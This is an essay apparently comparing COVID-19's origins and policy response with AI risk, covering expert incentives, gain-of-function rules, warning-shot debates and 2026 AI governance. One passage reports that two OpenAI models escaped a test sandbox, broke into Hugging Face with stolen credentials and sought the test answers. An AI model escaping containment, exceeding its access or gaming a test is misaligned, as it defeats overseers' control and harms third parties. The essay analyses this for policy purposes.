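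Financial interest is a plausible explanation for Daszak's conduct. His organisation depended on grants for the kind of work under suspicion, and the emails show that he knew how his signature would look. It is a less convincing explanation for how the wider field behaved. In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accident and a natural spillover both remained viable and that the Wuhan institute should open its records. Baric signed, although he had as much reason as almost anyone to avoid an inquiry. Some members of Congress suspected that a large NIH grant had rewarded Andersen for the "Proximal Origin" paper, but he testified that reviewers had scored the application in November 2019, before anyone knew of the outbreak.

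The evidence of political caution is more direct. In a February 2020 discussion of the paper, Andrew Rambaut, one of its five authors, wrote that accusing China of even an accidental release would cause an uproar. He suggested that since they could not distinguish an escape from natural evolution, they should settle for attributing the virus to natural processes. Andersen agreed, adding that he hated it when politics entered science. Alina Chan, a biologist who signed the 2021 letter, said that scientists had kept quiet earlier because they feared being associated with President Trump. The letter came out four months after he left office, but WHO's mission to Wuhan had also just published its report, which might have prompted the letter too.

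The case of David Morens, a senior adviser to Fauci, involved both loyalty and self-interest. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to conspiring to defraud the government by hiding records, according to ABC News' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026). Prosecutors said he used a private email account while helping a grant holder recover a cancelled bat coronavirus grant, part of which had gone to the Wuhan institute. They also alleged that the grant holder sent him wine and that he offered to earn it with a journal commentary arguing for a natural origin, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Senior NIAID Official Indicted for Concealing Federal Records During COVID-19 Pandemic*. Morens pleaded guilty only to the conspiracy, and prosecutors did not charge Fauci.

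Fauci's diary gives some reason to trust experts' judgment, or at least their sincerity. ABC News' *Takeaways from Anthony Fauci's COVID-era diaries* (2026) shows that in January 2020 he wrote that the market had amplified the outbreak but was not its source, and that he said nearly the same in an interview three weeks later. In later entries he was almost certain of a natural origin but kept an open mind about a leak. Worobey is a better example because he signed the 2021 letter calling for an investigation, which a scientist who was only protecting the field would have had no reason to do. He then analysed the early cases himself and concluded that the outbreak began at the market.

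The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, surveyed 168 experts for a 2024 report, most of them epidemiologists and virologists. On average they gave a natural origin a 77% chance and a laboratory accident 21%, according to the encyclopedia article *COVID-19 lab leak theory*. About a fifth thought an accident was the more likely explanation. The institute found similar views across academic disciplines and regions.

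The survey did not find virologists much more confident of a natural origin than epidemiologists, who mostly study disease in populations and would lose little from tighter laboratory rules. A large gap would be expected if virologists were protecting their own laboratories, so its absence weakens the argument that financial interest shaped their views. However, epidemiologists may defer to virologists on this question, in which case their agreement is not independent. People also chose whether to answer the survey, and those with unpopular opinions may have been more or less willing to do so.

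The survey is harder to reconcile with how the field spoke in 2020. The experts' average of 21% is slightly more than the chance of rolling a six with one die. Nobody should call a possibility that likely implausible or a conspiracy theory, and the evidence for a market origin was much weaker in February 2020 than when the experts answered.

Specialists' expertise best explains why most of them still favour a natural origin, though politics best explains why some sounded so certain at the start. A cleaner test of whether having a stake affects their judgment would be to take the evidence from an old outbreak whose cause is now known, remove the names and places, and compare the conclusions of specialists who have a stake with those of specialists who don't.

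Independent investigators also need access to the evidence. In 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the authorities blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist with no stake in the matter, found this plausible for years. After Russia let investigators in, he led the team that traced the deaths to a leak from a military plant. The WHO group had the expertise to evaluate a possible leak in Wuhan, but like Meselson in the 1980s, it could not get the records.

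### The rules on dangerous research

Wherever COVID-19 came from, there is one documented failure of self-regulation. In 2014, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in 2017, when it introduced a special review for the riskiest projects. The funding agency chose which projects to send to the reviewers, and it sent only a handful in several years.

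They never saw EcoHealth's bat coronavirus grant. NIAID had decided in 2016 that the experiments in Wuhan fell outside the funding pause, on the condition that EcoHealth would stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. EcoHealth had suggested that condition, and NIAID adopted it almost word for word. Some altered viruses later grew far better than the original in mice, and NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. Those viruses were too different from SARS-CoV-2 to have turned into it, but NIAID had relied on EcoHealth both to propose the safety limit and to report any breach of it.

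On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the subject. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused it in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. (That it took five years to get even a pause has become an argument about how governments might treat AI.)

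The order defined dangerous research broadly enough to include making a pathogen resistant to treatment. NIH then moved to suspend dozens of projects, including tuberculosis studies, which routinely deal with drug resistance. The White House science office had 120 days to write the permanent policy and missed the deadline. The order also set aside a stricter review system from the Biden administration that was due to start the day after the order. Scientists therefore faced a sweeping pause with little guidance about what it covered, and it was still unsettled who should review the work in the long term.

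### What a leak would imply about the worst pandemics

Even proof that COVID-19 leaked from a lab would only slightly change estimates of the most extreme biological risk. Excluding risk from AI systems that act on their own, Snyder-Beattie attributes about 5% of that risk to accidents by well-meaning scientists. He thinks a pathogen able to kill a large part of humanity would need many harmful traits at once, and that scientists would be unlikely to combine them by accident. Like Ord, he does not expect gain-of-function research to produce anything vastly worse than a natural virus. The one exception he knows of is mirror bacteria, which several well-intentioned scientists hoped to create. He keeps the figure at 5% in case there are others.

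Someone who accepts this estimate might learn for certain that COVID-19 leaked from a lab, and triple their estimate of the risk from such accidents. The 5 points would then become 15, and the total would rise by a tenth. The same increase would raise Ord's figure for engineered pandemics from 1 in 30 to about 1 in 27, still far below the 1 in 10 he gave for AI.

Snyder-Beattie assigns most of the remaining risk to terrorists and other non-state groups, and the rest to state weapons programmes. But he expects accidental or unauthorised releases to account for more than 80% of the danger from state programmes. If those programmes made up 30% of the total risk, such releases would add at least 24 percentage points to the 5 from civilian science. Tripling both figures would raise the total by nearly 60%. A leak from a civilian laboratory in Wuhan would be a weak reason to triple both, because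 it was already known from Sverdlovsk that weapons plants have accidents. Snyder-Beattie also warns against taking his numbers literally and says they rest on "vibes and heuristics".

His estimates imply that governments should focus on keeping dangerous tools away from malicious people, for example by making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. The 2025 order, which owed much of its support to fear of an accident, required officials to replace the existing screening rules within 90 days. They missed that deadline too, so the policy delayed a defence against deliberate attack.

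The origin matters much more to people worried about pandemics on the scale of COVID-19. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, which suggests it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If COVID-19 also came from research, two of the five respiratory pandemics since 1950 did. Even if the chance of a research origin is only 21%, as the surveyed experts estimated, the expected toll from this one possible accident is about 4 million deaths. That is reason enough for regulators to require strict laboratory safety without waiting for the origin to be settled.

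### AI companies as judges of their own risks

AI developers also assess the hazards of their own work, but their incentives in what they say publicly are less simple. Virologists benefit when people believe their research is safe, whereas many leaders of AI companies say their technology could be catastrophic while making large profits from it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

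Sceptics reply that such warnings are good for business, because they make the products sound powerful and may lead to regulations that smaller rivals cannot afford. Business motives can't fully explain the warnings, since academics with no product to sell signed the same statement. But a warning about AI in general does a company little harm. A company's report on what its own models are doing now is a better test of whether it can judge itself, because an unwelcome finding could delay a release or trigger a costly safeguard.

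Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up its research. METR reviewed the report and concluded in November that it had understated the acceleration. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. Within days, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy, though it said it was relying on expectations about future models, not on what it had observed.

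We can't infer a motive from the understatement alone. Anthropic might have wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing its threshold, but fast progress also appeals to investors, so its financial interest could have favored either understating or overstating progress. Its staff may also have honestly disagreed with METR about a quantity that is hard to measure. As with the virologists, internal messages from the time would help to distinguish these explanations.

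Unlike the WHO group, METR got access to the records while they still mattered, but it needed Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it. And many people who evaluate AI models know the people who build them, much as the virologists who assessed the Wuhan institute's work knew its scientists.

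Specialists who warn about AI and pandemics have interests too, because funding for safety research tends to grow with the perceived danger. A donor comparing the two causes has to rely on them, but can ask how each expert would gain or lose from the answer and give extra weight to those who speak against their own interest. Donors can also pay for reviewers whose income doesn't depend on the field, but access to evidence is harder to buy. China could withhold the early sequences and laboratory records because no rule obliged it to share them. An AI company could likewise withhold its training logs after an accident unless a law already required it to keep them and hand them over.

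## Does COVID-19 show that a disaster would not bring action on AI?

Many people who worry about AI expect governments to act once something goes clearly wrong. Ord relied on a version of this expectation when he halved his estimate of total existential risk. After COVID-19, some AI safety researchers argued that the expectation was misplaced. They reasoned that if governments had not taken cheap precautions against the next pandemic after 20 million deaths, they would do even less after a smaller AI disaster.

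### Krakovna and Soares

In 2020, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared the pandemic with a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years instead of days or months. Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one where world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Many people consider this safer because society could learn from early failures, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem.

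Krakovna pointed out that governments had the same advantages with COVID-19 and wasted them. SARS had shown what a new coronavirus could do, but most countries did not prepare for another. They could have bought protective equipment and built up testing in February 2020. As late as March, some articles dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. She expected similar mistakes with AI. Developers might not apply the lessons of weaker systems to stronger ones, and sceptics might dismiss each advance as "not real AI" until very powerful systems arrived. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved first. She described this as only a minor change to her view of AI risk.

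Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for a problem that builds up over years. He also noted that people can choose not to deploy a dangerous AI system, whereas they can't entirely prevent new diseases. His argument that the response was poor because the problems were unfamiliar was less convincing, and he conceded that governments had also failed at familiar ones.

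The SARS example is less discouraging than Krakovna's account suggests, because the Asian governments that SARS hit hardest rebuilt their defences afterwards. Most other countries failed to learn from it. This might matter less for AI, since companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems. But if an accident happened in one of those countries, the other would still have to learn from it.

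Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, made a harsher argument. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of more capable AI. In early 2021, he had urged effective altruists to do all they could to improve how governments handled biological risk, because it would be a practice run for AI. By October 2022, he thought they had achieved "approximately nothing". His main example was gain-of-function research, which governments were still funding. His argument has four premises:

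1. COVID-19 was a strong warning about dangerous virus research.
2. People who understood the danger tried hard to get governments to restrict that research, and failed.
3. Restricting AI is much harder than restricting a small field of virology.
4. A government that fails at an easier task after a warning will also fail at a harder one.

He concluded that a warning shot from AI would probably not make governments respond well enough to prevent a catastrophe.

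### Do the premises hold?

COVID-19 was a warning about virus research only if research might have caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, argue that even a remote chance of this should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, because few scientists do them and the benefits have been negligible. This is persuasive as a comparison of harms and benefits, since even a one-in-five chance of a laboratory accident implies millions of expected deaths. But a disaster with a disputed cause is a weak political warning, because the people who would face restrictions can deny that they were responsible. COVID-19 is therefore a better guide to how governments would respond to a disaster that AI might have caused than to one that everybody blamed on AI.

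There is also little evidence that effective altruists tried hard to restrict this research. One commenter complained that nobody in the debate had named a single campaign or policy paper. Another, LawrenceC, observed that even effective altruists who worked on biosecurity mostly focused on engineered pandemics or general defences. Soares was judging an effort that had lasted less than two years. By comparison, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures spent eight years and $100 million on a campaign that helped Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, win the power to negotiate drug prices.

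The US government ended or paused federal funding for much of this research in May 2025, so the claim that nothing had changed was fair in 2022 but is no longer true of the United States. The delay still supports part of Soares's case, since a response that takes five years might come too late for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also noted in August 2025 that there was little or no global coordination on the issue.

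The claim that AI is harder to restrict has better support. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, recalled research by Anders Sandberg which found that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons were not very effective in modern war, manufacturers had good substitutes for the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, and few people wanted to clone humans. Companies and armies, by contrast, expect to gain a great deal from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has made a similar point about nuclear weapons. Uranium and centrifuges were hard to obtain, and building more bombs did not make a country rich.

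AI might be easier to police than virus research in one respect. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so governments could restrict the supply, whereas many laboratories have the equipment to alter a virus. This advantage will shrink if better software lets developers do more with fewer chips.

The final premise is too strong. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even if the first is harder. A commenter called Mau gave the example of nuclear proliferation, which has been very slow even though countries had far stronger reasons to want nuclear weapons than gain-of-function research. LawrenceC answered that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and could coerce smaller countries. That explains the success, but the premise is still too strong, because governments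 did something harder than banning a few experiments when the most powerful ones had a reason to.

A weaker version of the premise is still reasonable, namely that failure after one disaster makes failure after another more likely. How much more likely depends on what someone believed beforehand. Suppose they thought it equally likely that governments act well after 70% of serious warnings or after only 20%. One failure lowers the probability of the 70% rate from 50% to 27% (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.27). The chance that governments act well after the next warning then falls from 45% to about 34%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why COVID-19 can justify more pessimism without settling the question. The fall would be smaller if the person doubted that pandemics and AI were similar cases.

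### When governments did act

Critics of Soares listed several threats that produced strong action. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to wars and new security agencies. Before 2000, governments and companies repaired software that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900 (the Year 2000 problem). The United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union, and astronomers track asteroids that might hit the Earth.

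These cases have features that COVID-19 lacked. The Year 2000 problem had a fixed deadline, programmers knew how to fix it, and each organisation stood to lose its own systems. The 2001 attacks had a clear culprit and threatened decision-makers personally. The commenter who raised several of these examples thought that such features explain a government's response better than its general competence does. An AI disaster might have some of them, but unlike the Year 2000 problem, dangerous AI has no known fix yet.

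A disaster can also prompt strong action against the wrong target. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States responded to the 2001 attacks partly by toppling the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them. Some American officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government had prepared beforehand. On this view, the policies officials already favour matter more than the size of the shock.

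A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so matching the best past performance would not be enough. Anyone relying on governments would need signs that advocates could get at least one of them to perform better than any government ever has. The defender added that COVID-19 was probably the closest thing to a rehearsal, and that rehearsal had failed. This reply is consistent, but it makes COVID-19 almost irrelevant. If handling AI requires more than any government has ever achieved, pessimism would be justified even if the pandemic response had been excellent. The disagreement is then about how difficult AI is, and a pandemic provides no evidence about that.

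Soares had more sympathy for the reply that advocates were too new and too junior in 2021 to have much influence, but he still asked why they should have so much more in 2041. In AI, advocates gained influence within only a few years. By 2026, the people asking for ways to slow AI included the head of one leading company and the chief scientists of others. Their seniority helps them be heard, but they also profit from the technology they want governments to control.

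Other critics thought Soares was looking at the wrong institution. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, hoped that a warning shot would change the behaviour of AI companies already worried about the risk. Shah also expected it to lead to more safety research and to help people inside companies argue for precautions. Two commenters put numbers on this kind of hope:

| Step | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
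|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | Under 10% | 75% |
| People respond to it | 80% (more safety research and more caution) | 50% (advocates have a good plan) × 35% (they have enough influence to carry it out) |
| The response is enough to avert disaster | 70% | 5% |
| All steps together | Under 6% | About 0.7% |

Their estimates differ most on whether a warning shot would happen and whether the response would be enough. Lifland counted any event that advocates could use as a warning shot, even one that represented their main fears poorly, which partly explains his 75% estimate. He considered 0.7% high for a single route to reducing AI risk. Larsen expected a warning shot to make OpenAI move most of its resources into safety research, and another commenter, habryka, offered to bet against him.

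### What a warning shot needs

In 2026, researchers at MIRI published a framework for judging which events could work as warning shots. They consider how likely an event is and whether it has six features. They also say that someone must have a workable policy ready, but they do not grade events on this. The table applies the six features to COVID-19, as a warning about risky virus research, and to a pandemic that someone causes with help from AI, as a warning about AI.

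| Feature | What it means | COVID-19 | Pandemic made with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | Enough time remains to prevent something worse | Yes | Uncertain |
| Visceral | People feel the harm | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden | The harm comes quickly enough to create a shared moment | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds need to change | Yes for most people, though specialists had warned of pandemics | Yes |
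| Attributable | People blame the technology | Disputed | Probably not |
| Followed by backlash | People turn against developing the technology further | Only partly | Probably not |

COVID-19 therefore had most of what a warning shot needs, but people disagreed about what it was a warning of. Someone who believed in a natural origin could reasonably respond by supporting regulation of the wildlife trade, and much of the public's anger went towards lockdowns and health officials. The framework explains the weak response to risky research without assuming that governments always ignore disasters.

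It would be even harder to assign blame for a pandemic made with AI help. Investigators would have to work out that someone had made the pathogen, and then that AI had contributed something important, which the pathogen itself might not show. An AI company could search its records for the attacker's conversations, but it may have kept only those that its safety filters flagged, and a filter that failed to stop the attacker might also have failed to flag the conversations. The company might prefer to hide what it found. An attacker could also spread the work over several accounts and models, or run a model on their own computers, where no company can monitor it.

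Even if a pandemic were clearly linked to AI, people might not turn against the technology. Doctors and scientists would probably use AI to design vaccines and track the outbreak, which would make it look like part of the solution. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI companies arguing that they must hurry to build a better system for pandemic defence. If the attacker had tricked a model into helping, the companies could say that a more intelligent model would have noticed. MIRI's researchers also worry that a severe pandemic could absorb governments' attention while AI development continued almost as before.

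Funders who compare pandemics with AI can't assume that an AI-assisted pandemic would at least make the world safer from AI. It might make the world less safe, because the aftermath could favour faster AI development. This is a reason to prevent such a pandemic, in addition to the lives that would be saved.

The framework is less useful for predicting how people will react to smaller events. MIRI's researchers contrast two cyberattacks. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. The researchers infer that people react more to disruption of daily life than to technical sophistication.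 However, the first serious AI incident of 2026 alarmed many of the people who build AI, though it disrupted almost nobody's daily life.

Their framework also comes from an institute that already wants an immediate halt, and they have not tested it against a large set of past disasters. The Year 2000 problem fits it poorly, because it shows that a visible shock is not always necessary. Engineers knew the date years in advance, and governments and companies acted even though no disaster had happened.

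### The restrictions of June 2026

The US government restricted advanced AI in June 2026, before any AI system had caused a mass-casualty disaster. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought it had similar capabilities.

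President Trump also signed an executive order that month on government review of powerful models before their release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that he delayed signing after industry objected, and that the final order allowed 30 days.

In his argument, Soares did not anticipate that a government which had struggled to restrict a small area of virology would force one of the world's leading AI companies to withdraw its best models. The government did so with export controls, a power it already had. LawrenceC had predicted something similar in 2022, arguing that the most promising measures were those governments already knew how to use.

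But these restrictions were brief, and they limited who could use finished models without stopping any company from training a more capable one. Officials were also worried about national security, and in other circumstances that worry could lead them to speed up AI development. The commenter quanticle had warned Soares's critics that the US government might take AI seriously mainly as a race with China.

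### The July breach and the employees' letter

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. The models found a previously unknown flaw that gave them internet access, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and reported it to the police before learning that OpenAI's models were behind it.

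Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called the incident the first real case of losing control of an AI system, although the immediate harm was limited. Soares said in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) that people should treat it as a warning shot. By MIRI's standards, the incident was sudden and clearly attributable to AI, but hardly visceral.

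One week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They explained that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone at once. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

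The letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the momentum for a pause or slowdown as historic. In MIRI's terms, the breach had created an opening before anyone had a finished policy, and the employees were asking for help to write one.

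### The accord, the pauses and the British proposal

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page agreement that followed the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards.

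The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). It mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. In December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards due by 31 January 2027.

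OpenAI also paused some of its own work. It deactivated the unreleased model involved in the July breach, and in August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after another research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had resumed training without live internet access and built a system that could quickly halt a model.

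On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. He indicated that these principles should come before a British law on AI.

| Move in 2026 | What it commits anyone to do | Who can enforce it |
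|---|---|---|
| Export restrictions, June | Anthropic had to suspend two models | The US government, which lifted the limits within weeks |
| Executive order, June | Federal agencies must set up a system for reviewing models before release | The president, who can change or revoke it |
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | Nobody |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | OpenAI stopped some work for days or weeks | OpenAI |
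| White House accord, September | Six companies promised controls, audits and board oversight | Nobody, unless it becomes law |
| British proposal, November | Nothing yet | Nobody |

### Do these moves refute the pessimists?

These events count against the claim that warnings about AI change nothing. Within about ten weeks of a breach that killed nobody, more than 1,100 AI workers asked for a way to slow down, OpenAI paused its most advanced training, and the largest American AI companies promised outside audits. After COVID-19, the US government took five years to pause the virus research that Soares wanted to restrict. Anyone who used the pandemic as a direct forecast for AI would have expected less action.

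Not all of this was a response to the breach. The export restrictions came before it, and AI's rapid progress that summer worried many people regardless of any accident. Signatories of the July letter wrote mostly about the speed of progress and the prospect of AI doing its own research. The year's events are therefore better evidence that fear of AI can lead to action than that accidents lead to action.

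Soares's actual prediction was narrower and has held up better. He doubted that governments would respond well enough to prevent a catastrophe, and the table lists no lasting, enforceable limit on training more capable systems. The president who hosted the accord spent that day promoting faster use of AI and promising not to "stifle" it. OpenAI's longest pause of its most advanced training lasted 11 days.

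The events of 2026 best support Hubinger and Shah, because a company with direct experience of the danger changed its behaviour before any law required it. But the change was much smaller than Larsen had expected. A company that fears losing its lead can pause briefly to repair its safeguards more easily than it can pause for a long time, which is why the July signatories wanted a way to slow everyone at once.

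The pandemic is also a reason not to judge the new promises too early. The White House's 2021 pandemic preparedness plan looked like a serious response until Congress declined to fund it in full. The AI accord will be tested in January 2027, when the minimum standards are due. If those standards let an auditor delay a dangerous model, and a company can't simply replace the auditor, the accord will have gone further than most of what governments promised after COVID-19.

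## Did the backlash against COVID-19 restrictions weaken support for precaution about AI?

Lockdowns, mask mandates and school closures left many Americans angry with the officials and scientists who recommended them. Campaigners for limits on AI also depend on experts who warn of a danger that most people cannot judge for themselves. If the anger spread from health experts to AI experts, COVID-19 made it harder to make progress on AI policy. Polls so far show little sign of this. The backlash did more obvious damage to defences against the next pandemic.

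### Laws against emergency powers

Kaiser Health News (2021) found that by September 2021, legislators in all 50 US states had proposed bills to curb public health powers, and at least 26 states had permanently weakened those powers. Republicans led the effort. The Network for Public Health Law's *Analysis of State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) counted 185 state laws between January 2021 and May 2022. Of these, 61 restricted emergency orders, for example by limiting how long an order could last or letting the legislature end it. Another 60 dealt with vaccines, and some banned mandates.

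The backlash has had lasting effects. NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026) reports that at least 11 states have made it harder to declare a public health emergency. Kansas and Utah limited the use of quarantine or isolation, while Florida, Oklahoma and Texas reduced the power to require masks. James Hodge, a public health law specialist at Arizona State University, defended some of the changes because they make officials more accountable for very restrictive measures.

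The harm a law does depends on when the legislature gets involved. Little time is lost if a governor can act at once and legislators review the order a month later. But if the governor needs their approval first, a week's debate could be very harmful. When cases double every three days, as they did in March 2020, they grow about fivefold in a week (2^(7/3) ≈ 5).

### Who lost trust, and in whom

In April 2020, 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest. Pew Research Center's latest survey, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (January 2026), puts the figure at 77%. Republicans account for most of the fall. Their confidence fell 22 percentage points by December 2021 and has barely changed since. It is now 65%, compared with 90% among Democrats. Scientists still rank at or near the top of the eight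 groups Pew asks about. Confidence in all eight fell between 2020 and 2023, so some of the decline for scientists may have had nothing to do with science.

The CDC lost far more support. In Gallup polls reported in Adkins (2026), *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*, the share of Republicans who rated its performance as excellent or good fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021. After Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary in 2025 and began to reshape the agency, the share among Democrats fell from 65% to 20% in two years, while the share among Republicans recovered to 32%.

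People can rate an agency's performance poorly and still follow its advice. *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that the share of Americans who trusted the CDC's health recommendations stayed at around 75% from 2022 to 2025, then fell to 50% in 2026. Almost all of the fall was among Democrats and independents. The largest recent loss of trust in the CDC is therefore a reaction to its new leaders, several of whom became prominent by criticising the pandemic response or vaccines.

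Vaccine refusal was the deadliest part of the backlash. Joshua Weitz, a biologist who studies epidemics, cites estimates in *Revisionism in the Wake of Covid* that more than 200,000 Americans died because they declined a COVID-19 vaccine. Surveys collected in *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* found that people who trusted science or health authorities less were less willing to be vaccinated. But most people did not reject vaccines in general. In the Harvard poll, 77% of adults, including majorities in both parties, still wanted schools to require vaccination. The share who considered childhood vaccines "very safe" rose from 54% in 2019 to 70% in 2022, then fell to 57%.

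### *In Covid's Wake*

The best-known academic case for the critics is *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee. Macedo describes himself as a fairly progressive Democrat. He and Lee explain their argument in an Undark interview, *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?* (2025).

They start with what experts believed before the pandemic. In 2019, WHO reviewed ways to slow a respiratory pandemic without drugs or vaccines. It found the evidence for them poor and advised against several, including border closures and quarantine for people exposed to the virus. Early in 2020, a WHO mission spent a week in China and recommended China's strategy to the whole world. Governments then adopted measures that their own advisers had recently doubted, and said they were following the science.

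Macedo and Lee also argue that the restrictions did not measurably reduce deaths. Lee compared the 50 US states and found that stricter states did not have lower death rates before vaccines were available. She concludes that nobody can show a systematic benefit, not that the measures had no effect. The restrictions most harmed people who could not work from home, and the models that guided policy included deaths but not lost schooling or income.

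Macedo and Lee's last charge is that experts suppressed dissent. In October 2020, three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting the most vulnerable people while everyone else resumed normal life and built up immunity. Francis Collins, then the head of NIH, emailed Fauci to call for a "takedown" of its premises. Macedo and Lee believe that scientists treated the possibility of a laboratory leak similarly.

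The fullest reply comes from Wendy Parmet, a public health lawyer who helped write a March 2020 open letter that the book criticises. In *Reflections and Revisionism*, Parmet (2026) accepts that experts were slow to recognise airborne spread and wrong to discourage masks, that restrictions worked less well than many had hoped, and that Collins and Fauci's attempt to quell the debate was troubling. But she disputes how much power the experts had. Governors set the rules, most governors were Republicans, and by the summer of 2020 most states were closer to the declaration's policy than to its critics'. Many states reopened bars before schools, although public health experts opposed this. She also doubts that "focused protection" could have worked in a country where about 176 million people had a condition that put them at high risk.

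Parmet notes that the comparison between states ignores that the virus crossed state borders and that people did not always obey the rules. The comparison could also hide a real benefit, because governors had more reason to impose strict rules where the outbreak was worse. Parmet cites a review that concluded that lockdowns reduced the impact of COVID-19 but had notable unwanted effects, and a 2024 study that linked state restrictions to fewer deaths. Studies that find a benefit face similar difficulties, so the size of the effect remains unsettled.

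Weitz thinks the book misses the main purpose of the restrictions, which was to delay infections until people could be vaccinated. If 80% of Americans had caught the virus and 1% of those infected had died, the death toll would have been more than 2 million instead of 1.2 million. This is a strong argument for delay in 2020, when a vaccine was less than a year away, but a weaker one for measures that continued after everyone at risk had been offered a vaccine.

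The charge of suppressing dissent is better supported than the claim that restrictions failed, since even Parmet accepts part of the charge. It also matters more for AI, because a person who thinks lockdowns saved lives can still conclude that experts hid their doubts, and be slower to believe the next warning.

### Four ways the backlash could reach AI

No published study appears to have asked the same people what they think of both COVID-19 restrictions and limits on AI, though that would be the obvious test. The available polls can only show whether the groups most hostile to the pandemic response are also less worried about AI or less willing to regulate it.

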